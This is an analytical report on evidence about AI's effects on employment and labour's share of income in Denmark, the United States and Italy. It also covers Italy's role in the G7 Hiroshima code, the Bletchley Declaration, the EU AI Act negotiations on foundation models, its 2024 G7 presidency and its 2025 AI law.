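The American studies infer AI's influence from occupations, without knowing which employers use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) use survey data on AI use in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the latest version of a paper they first circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

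Two years after the release, they found no average effect on users' earnings or hours and could rule out one larger than 2% in either direction. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains. Users' work had changed more than their pay. 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and at workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% had taken on entirely new ones. About a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or handling ethics and compliance, which gives some support to Sacconi's hope that people will keep the responsible part of the job.

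Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers' jobs more than others did. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, because if chatbots were replacing young workers, the cuts should have been larger where their use was encouraged.

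The Danish result is strong evidence about the first two years, but it does not settle whether AI replaces workers or helps them. Because it compares adopters with non-adopters, it would miss a change common to both, such as every firm hiring fewer juniors because its managers expected AI to do the work soon. It could also miss losses at firms whose customers had moved to competitors with AI. The data stop in December 2024, when AI at work mostly meant a chatbot and seldom an agent that could carry out a long task alone, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

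### Italian figures

AI does not appear to be replacing large numbers of workers in Italy. Istat (2026), the national statistics institute, counted 67,000 more people in work in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. Istat's *Occupati e disoccupati* (2026) gives an employment rate of 62.9% for June, unchanged from May. The unemployment rate rose by 0.4 percentage points to 5.7% that month because more people were looking for work, while the number employed held steady. The June figures are provisional and cover only one month.

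According to Istat's *Rapporto annuale 2026* (2026), older workers drove job growth between 2019 and 2025, while young people still struggled to enter the labour market and find stable work. Young Italians had the same trouble long before ChatGPT, and an ageing population raises the number of older workers in any case, so this pattern does not amount to an Italian version of the American result.

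Estimates of exposure to AI are much larger. In a 2025 study, the public research institute INAPP classed 92% of workers in financial activities as potentially replaceable, according to *Campania*, a summary by the trade union Fisac CGIL. The study used labour force data from 2018 to 2023. The figure describes the kind of work people do and does not count job losses or predict when they will happen.

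Colombo et al. (2026), in *Penetrazione dell'IA nell'occupazione in Italia*, argue that unemployment rates and job counts are poor at detecting rapid shifts within occupations. For example, an accountant who now spends the day correcting AI-generated drafts is still counted as an employed accountant.

### What would confirm or refute the forecast on jobs

Meloni did not say when people would become unnecessary, so good employment figures in 2026 cannot prove her wrong. They are evidence against any version of the warning in which mass job loss should already have happened.

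Her forecast would become much more credible if the gap among young Americans spread to experienced workers, layoffs rose as hiring fell, and the firms that used AI most made the largest cuts. The people affected would also have to stay out of work or settle for much worse jobs. The strongest evidence against her forecast would be the gap closing while firms used more and better AI. A Danish follow-up with data from 2025 and 2026 would be especially useful because it could show whether firms that adopt AI still resemble those that don't, now that the tools can do more.

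### Labour's share of income

Testing her forecast about wealth requires a different measure, labour's share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The rest goes mainly to the owners of companies, land and other property. As in the worked example, labour's share can fall even when employment and wages do not.

Neither of the main studies can measure AI's effect on profits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records, which do not include profits, and their finding that pay has adjusted little covers only base pay, not bonuses or shares. Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in total wage bills between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not, but the company accounts they used end in 2022, so they could not detect any later change in the adopting firms' profits.

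A fall in labour's share of national income would not be enough to show that AI was the cause. In the United States, that share had been falling slowly since about 2000, and economists have attributed the decline to causes including globalisation, weaker unions, earlier automation and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Profits also tend to rise before wages in a boom. Spending on data centres can raise chipmakers' profits well before AI replaces any office workers, which would be a different mechanism from the one Meloni described.

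To trace a fall in labour's share of income to AI, researchers would need company accounts that cover both wages and profits, linked to records of which firms use AI and when they started. If labour's share then fell further at those firms than at similar ones, and the gain went to their owners or AI suppliers rather than to customers, Meloni would have good evidence for her claim about wealth, even if everyone still had work. The payroll and chatbot studies do not establish a link between AI and a fall in labour's share.

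## Which rules Italy backed, and what its G7 presidency did

Meloni wanted rules in place before anyone could measure AI's effect on jobs or wages. But at the UN she asked only for "global governance mechanisms", which could mean anything from a treaty with inspectors to a voluntary statement of aims. By the end of 2023, Italy had joined other governments in producing three texts that made the phrase somewhat more specific: the G7's code of conduct, the Bletchley Declaration and a provisional deal on the EU's AI Act.

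### A code, a declaration and a law

On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders welcomed the code of conduct produced by the Hiroshima AI Process. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (G7, 2023) lists eleven actions for organisations that build the most advanced models. Under the code, developers should test their models before and after release, partly with outside testers, for dangers including help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. They should publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model, share information about incidents, and guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Where technically feasible, they should also mark AI-generated content.

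Any organisation may voluntarily endorse the code. The G7 leaders attached no penalties to it and presented it as guidance to follow while governments worked on more lasting rules. Its list of risks does not include job losses, and its only mention of workers is as people who could benefit from training in digital skills.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments agreed to work together to identify the risks of the most capable models, support scientific research on them and develop their own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ". They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities, but required nothing of them. The declaration matters mainly for its signatories, which included both China and the United States. For that reason, it came closest of the three texts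 to meeting the "global" part of Meloni's request.

The AI Act is the only one of the three with legal force. Senato della Repubblica e Camera dei deputati's *Conferenza sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), a briefing for Italian members of parliament, summarises the deal reached in December 2023. The law covers companies anywhere in the world if they put an AI system on the EU market or if its use affects people there. It bans a few uses, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work (except for medical or safety reasons). Software that screens job applicants or manages workers counts as high-risk, and its makers must show that it meets the law's requirements before they sell it. The largest fines are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

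The AI Act therefore gives workers some protection against an AI system that judges them, but none against one that does their job.

### Italy's position on foundation models

At Bletchley, enterprise minister Adolfo Urso called for binding rules and named President Biden's new executive order and the EU's work as examples, Business24 reports. He added that complex systems had already shown abilities that surprised their developers, and that innovation should not leave too much power with a few private organisations.

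Two days earlier, Urso had hosted the German and French economy ministers, Robert Habeck and Bruno Le Maire, in Rome. In a joint statement, the three ministers welcomed progress on the AI Act but asked for an "innovation-friendly" approach with fewer administrative burdens. The Italian Embassy in Paris reproduces the statement in *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*. Habeck said the law should set rules where the use of AI poses specific risks.

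On 18 November 2023, Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a non-paper, or informal document that sets out a negotiating position. They supported binding rules on the uses of AI but opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models, mainly because, they argued, the danger lies in the application rather than the technology. For example, if the same model can suggest recipes and rank job applicants, this approach would regulate the ranking. They also worried that heavy paperwork would keep European companies from competing globally.

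For the models themselves, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the G7's Hiroshima principles. Developers would have to produce a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, its limits and the results of tests for bias and security. A new governance body could check the cards, and companies could report developers that broke the code. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them later, after an observation period and an impact assessment, if developers repeatedly breached the transparency requirements without correcting the problem.

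Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), which carried a Reuters report, described the proposed commitments as voluntary but binding. They were binding only in that a developer would have had a duty to publish the card. For some years, a developer that failed to do so would probably have faced only bad publicity.

Urso's two positions are only partly compatible. Italy never opposed the AI Act as a whole, and "complex systems" might mean finished products rather than the models inside them. But his remark about surprising abilities supports regulating the models themselves, because if a model's developer does not know everything it can do, a company that builds a product on it knows even less. The paper also proposed the lightest requirements for the companies that build the most powerful models, the same companies in which Urso and Meloni feared power would concentrate.

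France and Germany had an obvious interest in light rules, since each had a prominent start-up building foundation models, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The main French and German business federations backed the proposal, according to *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act*, an article by the campaign Don't Spy EU. The campaign could not see why Italy would join them, because it thought Italy's many open-source software companies needed protection more. According to the briefing by the Senato della Repubblica e Camera dei deputati, the Italian government wanted Europe to keep pace with the United States and China, and wanted to spare small firms excessive obligations, throughout the negotiations.

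Italian researchers argued the opposite, citing the effect on small firms. In the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, an open letter dated 26 November, they warned that without rules for foundation models, the whole burden of complying with the AI Act would fall on the companies that use the models. An Italian firm that built a medical chatbot on an American model would have to guarantee the chatbot's reliability without controlling the model or knowing what data it was trained on. The researchers considered model cards and voluntary codes insufficient, "as experience has amply shown", and asked the government to support clear rules.

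The signatories included the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence, and Rita Cucchiara, who had just joined the government's committee on AI strategy.

The European Parliament was also opposed. Brando Benifei, an Italian member from the opposition Democratic Party and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Briganti (2023, *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules*) that the proposal contained "no incentive to respect self-imposed rules". He said OpenAI showed that companies with such power could be unstable, because its board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, that month and taken him back within days. Parliament's negotiators did, however, offer to accept a code if it came with basic obligations for every model and binding rules for those that posed systemic risks, according to Agence Europe's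 *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

The researchers had the better argument about companies that use models, because a rule protects nobody if those companies lack the means to obey it. The three governments had a stronger case about small companies that build models, since extensive testing takes up a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's.

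The deal of December 2023 largely followed Parliament's approach, but it set stricter rules for the largest models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must give technical information to the companies that build on it and have a policy for respecting copyright, with exemptions for most free, open-source models. A model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. At the time, only GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini were above that threshold. Developers of models above it must also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the models and disclose their energy use. Breaking these rules can cost a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

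Italy, France and Germany had explicitly opposed this two-tier system. The agreement kept codes of conduct as a way for developers to work out with the EU's new AI Office how to comply. According to ANSA's *AI agreement significant step forward say Urso, Butti* (2023), Urso and Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for innovation, nevertheless called the agreement "a significant step", while again asking for a simple and clear framework. The final law is dated 13 June 2024, the day Italy's G7 summit opened.

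### Preparing for the presidency

Meloni began promoting her G7 plans on the day of the UN speech, when she discussed the agenda with UN secretary-general António Guterres, as OnuItalia's *UNGA 78* reports. On 9 October her labour minister, Marina Calderone, told EU colleagues that the presidency's themes would include AI's impact on labour markets. ANSA (2023) quotes her as calling for coordinated initiatives to anticipate "displacement effects", and for social dialogue (talks between employers, unions and governments). Sunak offered British support at Bletchley, but neither government said what it would involve.

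The Italian government set up a committee of thirteen experts to help write a national AI strategy. AgID's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), a press release from Italy's digital agency, names Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist and president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence, as coordinator. Paolo Benanti, the friar who coined "algorethics", was a member. The committee finished on time, and in March 2024 Meloni thanked it for a document that the government was using as a starting point. She also announced that the venture capital arm of a state-controlled bank would invest €1 billion in AI through its funds, and that a national law was coming.

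She sounded less confident about global rules. At her press conference of 4 January 2024, she said that decisions on AI had to be global to be effective, but that the technology moved quickly and multilateral politics slowly. "I can't tell you whether we are still in time," she told reporters, according to the Italian government's *President Meloni's press conference* (2024). She promised a specific initiative on AI and the labour market before the leaders met in June. Vagnoni, Fonte and Balmer, in *Africa, AI to be key G7 issues for Italy, Meloni says*, took this to mean a special session.

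### The promised conference in Rome

The most concrete pledge of the autumn was the conference on AI and work that Meloni announced at Bletchley. It was to bring "scholars, managers and experts from all over the world" (as translated in Il Globo's *Commitment to overcome Middle East crisis*) to Rome to discuss methods and guidelines. The government would announce a date later, according to Realnews Magazine's *Italy to host 1st G7 summit on AI in 2024* (2023). A week after Bletchley, she repeated the plan to her ministers.

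There appears to be no public record that the conference took place or that the government cancelled it. The most similar event before the June summit was a symposium on the labour market called "AI and the Human Capital", whose participants included Benanti and representatives of the White House and OpenAI. But the Italian Embassy in Washington (2024) hosted it at the embassy on the evening of 12 March, which does not fit Meloni's description of the conference.

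An action plan most likely took the conference's place. In her message to the Seoul summit in May 2024, which the Italian government published in full, Meloni promised a G7 action plan on the use of AI in the labour market and did not mention a conference. She later sent a message to a conference called "AI and Work: governing the transformation, multiplying opportunities", but that event took place after Italy passed its AI law in September 2025, too late to be part of the presidency. Neither Decode39's *PM Meloni* nor 9Colonne's *When machines replace the mind* connects the event with the earlier pledge.

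### What the G7 agreed under Italy

The industry and digital ministers met first, in Verona and Trento in March 2024. They promised a toolkit for using AI in public administration, a report on its use by companies, a comparison of national digital identity systems and a working group on semiconductors. Some of these commitments were vaguer than Italy had wanted, according to *Intelligenza artificiale, al G7 primo schema sull'uso nella Pa*, a news report reposted by SIVeMP Veneto. The digital ministers met again in October to finalise the work, as IEU Monitoring (2024) had announced, and the OECD and UNESCO published the toolkit that month. The toolkit is practical, but it has little to do with the fear of replacement that had brought AI onto Meloni's agenda.

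On 14 June, Pope Francis became the first pope to take part in a G7 meeting when he joined a session on AI, energy, Africa and the Mediterranean at the leaders' summit in Apulia. Meloni put AI first among these subjects in her opening address (Italian government, *President Meloni's opening address at the working session 'Artificial Intelligence, Energy, Africa-Mediterranean'*, 2024). Business24 reports that Francis called AI a "fascinating and tremendous" tool. In *Italy's G7 2024 Presidency, AI Safety and the Debate on Its Future*, Davies (2024) sees the invitation to Francis as a sign of the subject's importance and as building on the Rome Call.

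Meloni had expected the Pope to contribute decisively to a regulatory framework as well as an ethical one. He brought moral authority and much press coverage, but the G7 adopted no binding rules. Just before the summit, CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that the G7's voluntary approach suited Meloni's "seemingly conflicted views" on technology.

Work received more attention in September, when the labour ministers met in Cagliari. Their main aim was an action plan for "human-centred" adoption of safe and trustworthy AI at work. ANSA's *Al via il G7 del lavoro a Cagliari, focus sull'Ia* (2024) says the ambition was to move from the Hiroshima principles to action. The meeting was the clearest fulfilment of Meloni's promise to make AI and jobs a G7 subject, although it came three months after the summit rather than before it.

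According to ANSA's summary of the closing declaration, the ministers said that AI can raise productivity, make workplaces safer, create good jobs, including for disabled people, and ease labour shortages. That is much closer to Sunak's description of AI as a copilot than to Meloni's picture of a world in which people are no longer necessary. All seven governments had to agree on the text, and they presumably found it easier to agree on training and safety than on a forecast of mass redundancy.

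The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members keep such commitments. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) assessed the leaders' commitment to work towards AI that "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". A member scored +1 for at least four strong actions, such as retraining programmes, 0 for one to three strong actions or several weak ones, and −1 for doing less than that or acting against the commitment. For June to December 2024, Italy and France scored 0, while the other five countries and the EU scored +1.

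Sharing last place is a little embarrassing for the country that had put the subject on the agenda. But the score should not carry too much weight, because it counts what governments did without measuring whether any worker benefited, concerns equal opportunities rather than job losses, and stops nine months before Italy passed its AI law.

G7 leaders had also promised tools to monitor whether companies applied the group's code of conduct. The OECD tested a questionnaire with companies during Italy's presidency and opened it for regular use in February 2025. In it, developers describe how they test models, manage risks and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers. Outsiders can now compare what companies claim to do, but participation is voluntary and nobody audits the answers.

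### Italy's law on AI

Italy adopted Law 132 in September 2025, and it took effect the following month. Da Rold writes in *Butti*, an interview with the undersecretary for innovation, that Italy was the first EU country with a national law fully aligned with the AI Act. Butti dismissed critics who saw only red tape and said that a technology with such potential and such risks needed boundaries. His government had itself warned about burdens on companies two years earlier.

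Some lawyers had doubted how well the bill matched EU law. While the bill was still before parliament, the European Commission sent Italy a detailed opinion, which is how it formally objects to a national draft. The legal scholar Camilla Burelli examined possible conflicts with the AI Act but stressed that the infringements were only presumed at that stage.

The law's provisions on work are modest. Employers must tell workers when they use AI, and the systems must be safe, transparent, non-discriminatory and compatible with human dignity. The law also created an observatory within the labour ministry to monitor AI's effects on employment and advise on policy. It does not tax or redistribute the gains from automation, and it gives employees no right to keep a job that AI can do.

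Only the rule on the intellectual professions, such as law and accountancy, directly addresses replacement. Professionals may use AI for supporting tasks, but human intellectual work must predominate in the service they provide, and they must tell clients which systems they use. This is the closest Italian law comes to Meloni's concern for the intellect. The rule will probably have little effect on employment, because a law firm could comply by having a senior partner do most of the thinking and AI do the research it once gave to trainees. It will also be difficult to measure whether human work predominates.

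Matteo Renzi, a former prime minister now in opposition, criticised the government over AI in the Senate, and Meloni replied that it had done more than talk. The law, the observatory and the investment funds support her reply, but they do less to address the warning she gave the UN. The law left many details to government decrees due by October 2026. The observatory can tell ministers which occupations are shrinking, but it cannot require employers to hire, retrain or keep anyone.
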